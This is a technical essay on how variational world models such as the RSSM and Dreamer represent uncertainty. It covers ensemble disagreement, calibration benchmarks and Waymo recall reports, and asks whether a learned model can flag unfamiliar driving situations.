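# Epistemic uncertainty in variational world models and how reliably it flags unfamiliar driving situations

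## What a variational world model is and what it can be uncertain about

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next, given its past observations and its actions. In driving, the observations are mostly camera images and the actions are steering, throttle and brake. A variational world model compresses each image into a small random description of the scene, called the latent state, and predicts how that description changes with each action. A planner can then try out a manoeuvre inside the model before the car makes it, and a driving policy can practise on imagined traffic. The idea predates deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey of the field, cites an early control system in which a separate module learned to predict the next input from earlier inputs and actions.

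On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A second filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and lists thirteen occasions when cars drove into freeway construction zones. Neither filing describes the kind of model inside the cars or gives any reason to blame a world model.

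Suppose a car plans with a learned world model whose training data contained almost no flooded lanes. When water comes into view, does any quantity computed from the model rise early enough for the car to slow down, hand over to a person or stop relying on its own predictions? *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) already listed overconfident predictions outside the training distribution among the main obstacles to planning with learned models.

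### The parts of the model

The same 2018 paper introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which became the core of the Dreamer agents and remains the reference design for variational world models. The RSSM has four parts. Below, x is the camera image, a is the action, z is the random latent state, h is a memory with no randomness of its own, and t marks the time step.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
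|---|---|---|
| Memory | hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the last action aₜ₋₁ | the new memory hₜ, a fixed list of numbers |
| Transition model | hₜ | a probability distribution over zₜ, before the new image arrives |
| Embedding model | hₜ and the new image xₜ | a probability distribution over zₜ, with the image taken into account |
| Observation decoder | hₜ and a sampled zₜ | a prediction of the image xₜ |

Take a car that follows a van. The memory first absorbs the last latent state and the fact that the car held its throttle steady. From that memory alone, the transition model might give a 90% probability that the van keeps its speed and 10% that it brakes. Then the image arrives with the brake lights on, and the embedding model gives 99% to braking. The model draws a latent state from this second distribution, the decoder tries to redraw the image from it, and the cycle starts again. (Real latent variables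 seldom have meanings as readable as "the van brakes". The example only fixes the order of events.)

Other papers call the embedding model the encoder, representation model or posterior, and they call the transition model the dynamics model or prior.

Hafner and colleagues found in 2018 that planning worked well only with both the memory and the random state. Purely random transitions make it hard to carry information across many steps because every step adds noise, while a model without randomness can predict only one future, and a planner easily exploits its errors. The design also passes everything the model takes from an image through the random sampling step, so the input has no other path to the reconstruction.

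The 2018 decoder output the mean of a Gaussian distribution whose variance was fixed at one for every pixel, which made its training loss equivalent to squared error. Because the variance was fixed, the decoder could not mark part of an image as doubtful, and the model could express uncertainty about the scene only in its latent state.

In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a present-day driving version for the MetaDrive simulator. Its embedding model receives a front-camera image of 120 by 80 pixels and five numbers about the vehicle, including speed, steering angle and yaw rate. The memory holds 512 numbers. The random state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) introduced this discrete form to replace the Gaussian variables of earlier versions.

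### The training objective

Ideally, training would make the recorded images as probable as possible under the model. That would require a sum over every sequence of latent states that could have produced them, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Variational inference, the method behind the word "variational", gets round the obstacle. The embedding model proposes latent states that would explain each image, and Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms) then yields a lower bound that one can estimate from samples. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

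ln p(images | actions) ≥ Σₜ ( E[ ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) ] − E[ KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ) ] )

Here q is the distribution from the embedding model, p(zₜ | hₜ) is the one from the transition model, and E is an average over latent states sampled from q.

The left-hand term inside the sum rewards reconstruction. It is large when the decoder, given the sampled latent state, assigns high probability to the image the camera recorded. The right-hand term is a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another. For discrete variables, it equals the sum of q ln(q/p) over all values. In the van example, where the transition model gave braking a probability of 10% and the embedding model gave it 99%, the penalty is about 2.2 nats. If the van had kept its speed and the embedding model had given that 99%, the penalty would have been about 0.07 nats.

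This penalty trains the transition model to predict the embedding model's output and discourages the embedding model from encoding detail that the transition model could not have predicted. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, it produces a degenerate solution in which the latent state is perfectly predictable because it contains almost no information.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the DreamerV3 paper, deals with this in three ways. It splits the penalty in two, weighting the pull on the transition model at 1 and the pull on the embedding model at only 0.1. It switches the penalty off whenever it falls below 1 nat. It also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the output of both models, so that neither output distribution can put all its probability on one outcome.

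These engineering choices affect how well the KL term can serve as a warning signal. Training stops reducing the term once it falls below 1 nat, so small differences below that level mean little. The uniform mixture also limits how high the term can go. With 32 values per variable, it keeps every value's probability at or above about 0.0003, so a single variable can contribute at most about 8 nats, however strange the image.

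The reconstruction term also has a weakness for driving, because it measures error over pixels, and lane markings and nearby vehicles cover few of them. Li and colleagues added outputs for the distance to the lane edges and for the positions and speeds of up to three neighbouring vehicles, because reconstruction alone can neglect them. Similarly, a small strange object far down the road can be very important for driving but barely affect the ELBO.

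After training, the model can run without images. The memory takes in an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and that state goes back into the memory for the next step. A multi-step prediction made this way is called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) makes a useful distinction by reserving "trajectory" for a sequence from the real environment. Li and colleagues' agent learns to drive from 15-step rollouts.

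A rollout uses the embedding model only for the starting state, so no new image corrects later mistakes. The ELBO also doesn't train rollouts directly, because its KL term compares predictions only one step ahead. Hafner and colleagues noted in 2018 that when a model has limited capacity, the best fit for one-step predictions is generally not the best fit for multi-step predictions. They proposed an additional multi-step loss, though their final RSSM agent did not need it.

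### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensors, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a car cannot be sure whether the van ahead will brake, because the van's driver may have seen a dog that the car's camera cannot see. More data would improve the estimate of how often vans brake in such a place, but it would not reveal what this van is about to do. Aleatoric uncertainty does depend on what the car can observe, so a radar that detects the vehicle in front of the van would make some of the braking predictable.

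Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and suitable training data would remove it. For example, when a mobile crane in the next lane turns, its rear end swings out over the neighbouring lane. A model trained only on cars, vans and lorries has no examples of this. The swing involves little randomness, so a model trained on enough recordings of cranes would predict it well.

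One way to make the difference precise is to imagine all the models that fit the training data about equally well. If they all give the van a 10% chance of braking, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of them give the crane no chance of swinging into the lane and the other half give it 20%, the average is again 10%, but there is also epistemic uncertainty because the data do not determine which half is right. A single RSSM has one set of weights and is therefore only one of these models, so the variance it predicts does not measure epistemic uncertainty.

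A variational world model can lack knowledge in either of its two random parts, the embedding model and the transition model. Slush on the lens produces images that the embedding model never learned to interpret, even though the traffic may be moving normally. On black ice, the image looks like an ordinary damp road and the embedding model handles it well, but the transition model wrongly predicts that braking will slow the car. An alarm that monitors only one of these parts will miss problems in the other.

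Many authors do not distinguish between these kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues write that the random state "captures uncertainty" without specifying which kind. Hu (2022), in the abstract of the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, says that a world model should fill in noisy or partly hidden inputs and predict different possible futures. Both requirements concern the scene and the sensors, not gaps in the training data. Omitting the distinction is reasonable for generating varied futures, because one source of randomness is enough. An alarm for unfamiliar situations needs the distinction, because otherwise the car would sound the alarm at every busy junction, where much is uncertain even when the situation is familiar.

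### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set, so snow is OOD for a model trained in Phoenix but not for one trained in Helsinki. Researchers usually create OOD cases by leaving a town, a type of weather or a class of object out of the training data and then testing on it.

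The definition is of limited use for judging a single moment of driving. A deer on the road may belong to the training distribution but appear only twice in a million frames, in which case the model has learned almost nothing about deer. Judging such a moment involves at least four separate questions.

Whether an input is unusual is a question about the data alone, and one could answer it without a world model, by comparing the image with the training images. This is difficult, partly because deep generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

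Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that remains because the training data didn't settle what the model should predict. A lorry with a landscape painted on its side is an unusual input, but if it moves like every other lorry, the training data may be enough to predict its motion. Black ice is the opposite case, because the image looks ordinary but the training data doesn't settle what happens next.

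Whether the prediction is wrong is a third matter, which the car can check only afterwards. A model with little relevant training data can still be right by luck, as when the crane goes straight on, and a model with plenty can be wrong because the van brakes after all.

Danger is also distinct from uncertainty. A child running between parked cars is dangerous even if the training data contained thousands of such scenes and the model predicts every step correctly. The model can also be entirely wrong about how a plastic bag will blow across the road without putting anyone at risk.

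The flood recall shows that a situation can be dangerous without being wholly unfamiliar. The Waymo car detected water that might be impassable, which it could do only because its developers had prepared it to detect flood water. Its error was to slow when it should have stopped, and even a perfect novelty detector would have done little to prevent that.

The roadworks recall is less clear-cut. Waymo said the May events in the San Francisco Bay Area happened because the driving system prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. A measure of unfamiliarity might have caught only the failure of recognition. The remedy that Waymo began installing in June addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is a simple way to act on uncertainty.

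It did not end the problem. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eleven further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. The company has recalled 4,488 vehicles, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. California had already barred them from its freeways starting 11 November, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

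The confusion between the four questions also affects how researchers score a detector. They usually use the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two unfamiliar scenes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three familiar ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. What this figure measures depends on how the cases are labelled. If "unfamiliar" means "filmed in fog", it measures how well the score picks out unusual inputs. Some researchers instead label cases by whether the model's prediction failed, so the AUROC measures how well the score picks out those failures. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.9 may therefore be good at different tasks. The AUROC also doesn't determine where to set the alarm or how many false alarms a day of ordinary driving would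 bring.

### Where driving research uses these models

A world model is variational in the strict sense if it learns by maximising an evidence lower bound (ELBO), with a KL term that ties an embedding model to a transition model. Only some world models in driving research meet this definition.

MILE (Model-based Imitation Learning), which Hu developed in the 2022 thesis, learns a world model and a driving policy together from camera images and recordings of an expert driver, without rewards. Its variational lower bound covers the expert's actions as well as reconstructions and transitions. Hu tested MILE in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in a town and weather conditions absent from the training data. The model also drove "in imagination" for stretches of the route, receiving no images and continuing from its own predicted states. In one example, it negotiated a roundabout this way.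 Tests like these measure how well a car drives under unfamiliar conditions, not whether the model detects that the conditions are unfamiliar.

Dreamer-style agents learn by trial and error rather than imitation, mostly in rollouts. This appeals to driving researchers because it can require far fewer interactions with the simulator. Li and colleagues report that their agent reached a return of nearly 200 after 80,000 interactions, while PPO, a standard method that uses no world model, was still below 150 after 300,000. The best-known examples in CARLA are Think2Drive, Raw2Drive and SEM2. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes Think2Drive as a neural simulator in which the planner runs many imagined drives in parallel. It also lists EGADS, a reinforcement-learning system that compresses the driving history by variational inference.

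*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, mentions two newer designs, TransDreamer and STORM, which replace the recurrent network with a transformer but keep the objective. They still have a random latent state and a KL term, so most of what holds for the RSSM holds for them.

Large video world models work differently. Zeng and Dong's comparison lists GAIA-2, a driving-video generator from the British company Wayve, as a diffusion model, which produces frames by removing noise step by step. Models of this type often compress images with a variational autoencoder, but the part that predicts the future has no KL term linking it to an embedding model. Even the Dreamer line has moved this way. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns to compress video by filling in masked parts of it and learns the dynamics through "shortcut forcing",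 a relative of diffusion training.

The available warning signals depend on the type of model. An RSSM produces two distributions over the same latent state, one before incorporating the image and one after, and the gap between them can be measured with negligible extra computation. A diffusion model offers no direct equivalent. Comparing several separately trained models works for either type, but requires training and running all of them.

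## What the model's own predicted spread measures

A transition model outputs a probability distribution that can be narrow or wide. In a discrete RSSM, a distribution with 99% on one of 32 values is narrow, and an even split across all 32 is as wide as possible. Gaussian versions instead output a mean and a variance, and the variance measures the width. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) used 64 Gaussian variables in an RSSM that learned from expert driving in CARLA. Because the model already computes this width, using it as an alarm would take almost no extra computation. Whether the alarm would work depends on what the width comes to represent during training.

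### How training sets the width

Take one Gaussian latent variable and a set of training moments at which the memory is practically the same. At each moment the embedding model sees the image and outputs a mean m and a variance s². The transition model has not seen the image, so it must give all these moments the same mean μ and variance σ². The KL penalty for one moment is

KL = ln(σ/s) + (s² + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½

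The average penalty is smallest when μ is the average of the m values and

σ² = average of ( s² + (m − μ)² )

The ideal variance is therefore the embedding model's own average variance plus the scatter of its means around the prediction. For a discrete variable, the best category probabilities are simply the average of the embedding model's probabilities. If the van braked at ten of a hundred similar moments, and the embedding model recognised every case with near certainty, the transition model learns to give braking about 10%. (DreamerV3's 1-nat threshold lets training stop a little short of this optimum.)

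The predicted spread reflects both real variation in traffic and poor fit. For example, a network too small to tell gentle braking from hard braking models the difference as noise. Both kinds of spread come from the recordings, because the training objective is a sum over recorded moments and has no term for situations that nobody recorded.

The network outputs a variance for every input, including a crane when it has never seen one. That variance depends on how weights fitted to vans and lorries happen to extrapolate. If the embedding model places the crane close to lorries, the transition model will probably predict a narrow spread for it, as it does for lorries.

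Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained networks to predict the next state of simulated robots as a Gaussian. For one variable with true next value y, predicted mean μ and predicted variance σ², the loss was (μ − y)²/σ² + ln σ², summed only over recorded transitions. Away from those transitions, the predicted variance took arbitrary values. It sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes grew extremely large, either of which can disrupt planning.

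One could add artificial unfamiliar inputs to the training set and train the network to predict high uncertainty for them. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) discusses methods of this kind and points out that one of them makes the strong assumption that inputs drawn uniformly at random can stand in for unfamiliar ones. This assumption fails for camera images, because uniformly random pixels look like static rather than an unfamiliar object such as a crane.

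### Why the RSSM overestimates noise

The predicted spread can be wrong on familiar data too. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the RSSM's training objective leads it to overestimate aleatoric uncertainty because the embedding model ignores later images.

On the road, a car can estimate the current latent state only from the images so far, which is called filtering. During training the whole recording is available, so later images can also help correct the estimate of an earlier state, which is called smoothing. The exact distribution over latent states requires smoothing, but the RSSM uses filtering even in training.

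The ELBO is lower than the true log-probability of the images by a gap that measures how far the embedding model's proposals are from the exact distribution. Leaving out the memory, as Becker and Neumann do, the gap for an RSSM is

gap = Σₜ E[ KL( q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ and all later images and actions) ) ]

The distribution on the right uses information that the one on the left does not, so in general training cannot close the gap between them. This is true even in a linear system with Gaussian noise, where smoothing would close the gap completely.

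Becker and Neumann illustrate the effect with a man who says there is a hamster in his box. You believe him, and then a cat jumps out. Smoothing lets you revise your earlier belief and conclude that he lied, but filtering doesn't, so you can only explain the cat by supposing that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Similarly, if a driving model trained with filtering represents a distant figure as a signpost, and the figure then steps off the kerb, the model learns that signposts occasionally become pedestrians. Its transition model therefore assigns too much probability to unlikely changes.

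They then measured the effect in a small system with known noise. It had four state variables that oscillated with slight damping, a transition variance of 0.01 and an observation variance of 0.025. They learned the transition matrix and the transition variance from 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and fixed everything else at its true value. The smoothing objective recovered the variance of 0.01. The RSSM objective produced a much larger variance, and its transition matrix was about ten times further from the truth. Using a neural network instead of exact formulas for the smoothing made no difference, which suggests that the objective caused the errors.

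This small system had no deterministic memory, actions or discrete variables. The argument should carry over to current RSSMs because they also filter, but the experiment doesn't show how large their excess is. *KalMamba* (2024), which builds on this work, also attributes RSSMs' difficulty in estimating uncertainty to their loose bound.

### Extra noise as a substitute for epistemic uncertainty

Becker and Neumann argue that agents built on the RSSM perform well partly because it overestimates the noise. An agent that learns by trial and error keeps reaching states that its model has seldom seen, and confident mistakes there can keep it from discovering the behaviour it needs. Chua and colleagues guarded against this by estimating epistemic uncertainty explicitly. The RSSM makes no such estimate, but its inflated noise keeps the transition model from becoming overconfident when it overfits.

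To test this, they gave the RSSM an additional network that ran backwards through the images, so that training used smoothing. Performance fell on simulated robot tasks, where returns range from 0 to 1,000. The return of the planning agent from Hafner and colleagues' 2018 paper dropped from 627 to 520 for a running cheetah and from 783 to 233 for catching a ball in a cup. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty about the weights by switching off random units, did not restore the lost performance.

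I would be too quick, however, to credit the whole drop to the missing noise.

At control time there are no later images, so the backward network receives only the current one, unlike in most of its training. Becker and Neumann themselves suspected that the added network was a poor design.

The Variational Recurrent Kalman Network (VRKN) encodes each image as a point in latent space and a variance that reflects how informative the image is. The Kalman update, which is Bayes' rule for Gaussians, then combines this point with the predicted one, giving more weight to whichever has the lower variance. If the prediction has a variance of 1 and the image a variance of 3, the estimate moves a quarter of the way from the predicted point to the image's point. Transitions are linear around the current estimate, so standard formulas can carry information from later images back to earlier states (smoothing)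 without an additional network. The VRKN has no separate deterministic memory, and it applies Monte Carlo dropout to the transition model.

With a Dreamer agent, the VRKN without dropout reached a return of 442 at swinging up a pole on a cart, against 837 for the RSSM. Dropout raised the VRKN's return to 819. On a reaching task, dropout raised it from 291 to 646, against the RSSM's 562. Across the standard tasks, the VRKN with dropout roughly matched the RSSM, while adding dropout to the RSSM changed little on average. This fits the hypothesis, because dropout helped only the model that lacked the excess noise.

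The evidence is indirect, though. It consists of returns on simulated robot tasks, and Becker and Neumann switched dropout off for the final evaluation, so the gains came from better training and not from a warning signal at run time. They also did not test whether the RSSM's excess noise grows in unfamiliar states. Their explanation gives little reason to expect this, since they attribute the excess to recorded sequences in which a later image contradicted an earlier estimate. The excess should therefore be largest where early estimates in the training data were often wrong, which is not necessarily where data was scarce.

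The VRKN did better than the RSSM when observations were poor. When the agent received only every fourth to eighth image and its actions were noisy, the VRKN scored 633 at catching the ball and the RSSM 203. When walls slid across the image, the VRKN scored 704 with a walking robot and the RSSM 602. The VRKN also gained from combining occasional images with frequent readings of the robot's own position, much as a car combines sensors that run at different rates. But when floating discs appeared in front of the walking robot, the RSSM scored slightly higher, with 565 against 540.

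### Checking a forecast against one real future

Becker and Neumann could call a variance too large because they had set the true variance, but nobody knows the true distribution for real traffic. A forecast is calibrated if events it assigns a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and checking this seems to require many repetitions of the same situation.

Two benchmarks avoid the problem by using scenes with known odds. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) had six video models generate dice rolls, card draws and similar events, 32 times per scene. Of the 44 model-scene combinations that could be tested, 28 were significantly miscalibrated, mostly because the videos concentrated on too few outcomes. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 50 scenarios, and none consistently matched the known odds while covering the possible outcomes.

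The true odds in driving recordings are unknown, and each situation happened only once, so *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank test from weather forecasting. Suppose a model samples two futures, in which the gap to the van ahead after four seconds is 20 m and 26 m, and the real gap turns out to be 23 m. If the model's distribution is correct, all three numbers are independent draws from it. The real gap is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest, so it falls outside the range of the two samples two times in three. With 16 samples, the real outcome has 17 equally likely positions and falls outside the range of the samples in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%.

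This holds for a distribution of any shape, so ranks from a quiet road and a busy junction can be pooled, and one real future per history is enough.

A forecast that ignores the scene can also pass. Imagine that in half of all histories the van brakes and the gap ends up between 5 and 15 m, while in the other half it drives on and the gap ends up between 25 and 35 m. A scene-blind forecast draws two samples from the overall mixture every time. The real gap then takes each position with these probabilities:

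| Histories | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van brakes | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 |
| The van drives on | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 |
| Both together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Because the errors cancel when pooled, Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the scene-blind forecast's error each model removes. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a forecast for missing the outcome and for being needlessly vague.

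Liu and colleagues tested eleven models on 200 histories from Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in US cities. Each history was two seconds of front-camera video, which the models had to continue for six seconds. Each model generated 16 futures per history, for a total of 35,200. Tracking software measured the gap to the vehicle ahead, the positions of other vehicles and the distance the camera car travelled. Before measuring the real future, they passed its video through the model's own image compressor so that compression artefacts affected real and generated videos equally. They fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before measuring any test clip.

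| Model | How it generates video | Real outcome outside all 16 samples | Spread ratio | Error removed relative to a scene-blind forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | diffusion or flow | 28.0% | 0.76 | 56% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | diffusion or flow | 29.5% | 0.70 | 45% |
| ReWorld-Video | diffusion or flow | 30.2% | 0.79 | 37% |
| Wan2.1-VACE | diffusion or flow | 40.6% | 0.66 | 34% |
| DrivingWorld | token by token | 42.4% | 0.63 | 18% |
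| Cosmos3-Edge | diffusion or flow | 43.8% | 0.67 | 6% |
| Epona | diffusion or flow | 49.5% | 0.57 | 26% |
| LTX-2.5 | diffusion or flow | 50.2% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Vista | diffusion or flow | 51.2% | 0.49 | −17% |
| VaViM | token by token | 54.5% | 0.36 | −30% |
| DriveLaW-Video | diffusion or flow | 61.2% | 0.42 | 12% |
| A correct model | | 11.8% | 1 | as much as the history allows |

The spread ratio divides the average distance between two samples by the average distance from a sample to the real outcome. It does not depend on the number of samples. For a bell-shaped, correctly centred forecast, a ratio of 0.76 would mean that the samples are spread only 64% as widely as the real outcomes.

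A real outcome can fall outside the samples because they are too close together or because they are all shifted to one side. For Orbis 2, Cosmos3-Nano and ReWorld-Video, real outcomes fell on both sides of the samples, which suggests that the samples were too close together. Epona tended to overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead, and VaViM underestimated it. The largest shifts were in the car's own motion, where several models got the speed wrong almost from the start.

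The measurements have errors, with a median of 1.3 m for the gap. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the real future with a generated one, the ranks were close to uniform, so the method did not cause the misses.

### Too wide in one model, too narrow in another

These results concern different models and different quantities from Becker and Neumann's, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to contradict each other. None of the eleven video models is variational, so the reason the RSSM overestimates noise does not apply to them. Nine generate frames by diffusion or the closely related flow matching. The other two, DrivingWorld and VaViM, are autoregressive and predict compressed pieces of video one after another.

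Becker and Neumann measured the variance of a single step in latent space, whereas Liu and colleagues measured distances on the road up to several seconds later. An RSSM could have too much noise in each latent step and still predict too narrow a range of gaps, for example if the decoder barely responds to the noisy variables. The video models also had to predict what their own car would do, while an RSSM is given the planned steering and throttle. Liu and colleagues did not test an RSSM, so we cannot tell from their results whether its predicted range would be too wide or too narrow on the same histories.

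Sampling settings also affect the spread. In a test with dice, Sadeghi and colleagues varied one model's guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the video. The model put 17% of the probability on the wrong faces at the lowest setting and 51% at the highest. VaViM's standard settings would have produced 16 identical futures for each history, so Liu and colleagues used different settings. An alarm based on spread would need recalibrating after any such change, even though the model's knowledge stays the same.

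### What the spread says about an unfamiliar scene

When a model is calibrated for the kind of traffic around the car, its spread helps a planner decide how much room to leave. If the predicted gaps range from 5 to 30 m, the planner should leave more room than if they all lie near 20 m. This extra caution is a response to variable traffic, and it is appropriate at a busy junction that the model knows well.

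A predicted spread that is right on average can still be wrong in an unfamiliar scene. Suppose one history in a thousand contains a crane, and the real outcome falls outside the model's samples in every one of those histories. For an otherwise perfect model, the overall rate of such misses would rise from 11.8% to less than 11.9%, which no test of 200 histories could detect. Liu and colleagues did not separate familiar histories from unfamiliar ones, so their results cannot show whether the spread grows in new scenes.

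There is some evidence that irrelevant details can affect generated outcomes more than physics does. Pu and colleagues found that the odds of the generated outcomes changed too little, or in the wrong direction, when they altered the physics of a scene, such as the tilt of a balanced pencil. Adding irrelevant text to a picture of a ball falling through pegs also shifted the odds. If driving models behave similarly, an unusual advertisement on a lorry might change the predicted spread more than an unusual load would.

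A wide spread is therefore ambiguous, since it can come from a busy junction or from arbitrary extrapolation. A narrow spread is more dangerous to rely on. If all 16 sampled futures show the crane driving straight ahead, this may be because cranes reliably do so or because the training data contained no crane that turned. All 16 come from the same weights, so drawing a thousand more would not show what a second network that fits the same data equally well would have predicted.

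## Measuring uncertainty in the transition model by disagreement

The direct way to find out what other networks would have predicted is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same recordings but start with different random weights and receive the data in a different order. Where the recordings contain many similar moments, the networks learn to make similar predictions. Where there are none, each prediction depends on the network's starting weights and how it extrapolates, so the predictions tend to differ. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) used these differences to guide exploration by rewarding an agent for visiting places where several models of the environment predicted different next states.

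### Splitting the variance

Suppose each of K members outputs a Gaussian forecast with mean μₖ and variance σₖ². Pick a member at random and draw an outcome from its forecast. By the law of total variance, the variance of that outcome is

total variance = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The mean of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

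For example, five members predict the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres, each with a variance of 1.

| Vehicle ahead | Members' means (m) | Mean of the variances | Variance of the means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 20.1, 19.9, 20.0, 20.2, 19.8 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Crane | 14, 18, 20, 23, 25 | 1 | 14.8 | 15.8 |

Both ensembles predict 20 m on average, and any single member would give a standard deviation of 1 m in both scenes. The ensemble's standard deviation is 1 m behind the van and 4 m behind the crane. (Some papers divide by K − 1 instead of K, which turns 0.02 and 14.8 into 0.025 and 18.5.)

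For discrete latent variables, entropy replaces variance. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. In the earlier crane example, where half of the members gave a swing no chance and half gave it a 20% chance, the averaged forecast has an entropy of 0.325 nats and the members' own entropies average 0.250 nats, so the epistemic part is 0.075 nats. If every member gives the van a 10% chance of braking, the two entropies are equal and the epistemic part is zero.

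Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance is arbitrary away from its training data, so the aleatoric part may be uninformative in an unfamiliar scene. The epistemic part is also a rough estimate when K is small. If K is 5 and the means were independent draws from a Gaussian, the typical error of their estimated variance would be about 70% of the true value.

### Attaching an ensemble to a world model

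Training five complete world models would multiply the most expensive part of the work by five. Each would also end up with its own latent coordinates, so one could not compare their latent states directly. Researchers therefore often keep a single world model and attach an ensemble of small networks to it. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Train the world model on the recordings and freeze it.
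2. Run the recordings through the embedding model again, and store each latent state together with the action taken and the latent state that followed.
3. Train K small networks on these triples, each from its own random starting weights, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action.
4. On the road, give all K networks the current latent state and a planned action, and measure how far their predictions differ.

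*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses this method in UNISafe, a system that overrides a robot's actions when they would lead to a known failure or to a state unfamiliar to its world model. The ensemble had five members for a robot arm and ten for a simple simulated car. Each member had five layers and output a mean and a variance. Computing the next latent state and its uncertainty took less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer.

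The design goes back to Plan2Explore, an RSSM-based method that Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). Plan2Explore keeps training the world model while it trains five predictors, which predict features of the next image instead of the random latent state. Each predictor outputs only a mean, with its variance fixed at 1.

Plan2Explore was designed to seek out unfamiliar states, whereas an alarm should help a car avoid them. Its policy is trained in rollouts, with a reward wherever the predictors disagree. The agent then visits those states and adds the new recordings to the training set, which reduces the disagreement. Disagreement falls even where outcomes are random, because predictors trained on squared error all converge to the average outcome. The agent therefore stops earning reward at a busy junction once it has seen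 enough of it.

Sekar and colleagues justify the reward as an approximation to information gain, which is how much the next observation would reveal about the correct weights. The gain equals the total entropy of the forecast minus the entropy that would remain if the weights were known. When each ensemble member's variance is fixed, the remaining entropy is constant, so the gain depends only on how far apart the members' means are.

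*InDRiVE* (2025) applies the method to driving with DreamerV3. Its predictors output probabilities for the 32 possible values of each of the 32 latent variables. The disagreement score is the variance of each probability across the predictors, averaged over all 1,024 probabilities. Training the predictors does not change the world model's weights. If it did, training could reduce disagreement by altering the latent states, even if the model had learned nothing more about traffic.

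An ensemble of this kind can score an action before the car takes it, because it doesn't need an image of the next moment. A planner could compare overtaking the crane with staying behind it and reject the manoeuvre on which the members' predictions disagree.

### Three ways to score disagreement

Plan2Explore's score is the variance of the means, summed over the predicted variables:

V = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖²

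It ignores the variances that the members predict. UNISafe instead uses the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which compares whole distributions. It follows the same subtraction as the entropy split above but replaces ordinary entropy with quadratic Rényi entropy, H₂(f) = −ln ∫ f(z)² dz. If fₖ is the forecast of member k, then

JRD = H₂( (1/K) Σₖ fₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H₂(fₖ)

The ordinary entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula, and estimating it by sampling is slow in a large latent space. The quadratic version needs only integrals of products of two Gaussians, which do have one. With Cᵢ for the covariance of member i,

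JRD = −ln( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ ) + (1/K) Σᵢ ln Dᵢᵢ

Dᵢⱼ = |Cᵢ + Cⱼ|^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Cᵢ + Cⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) )

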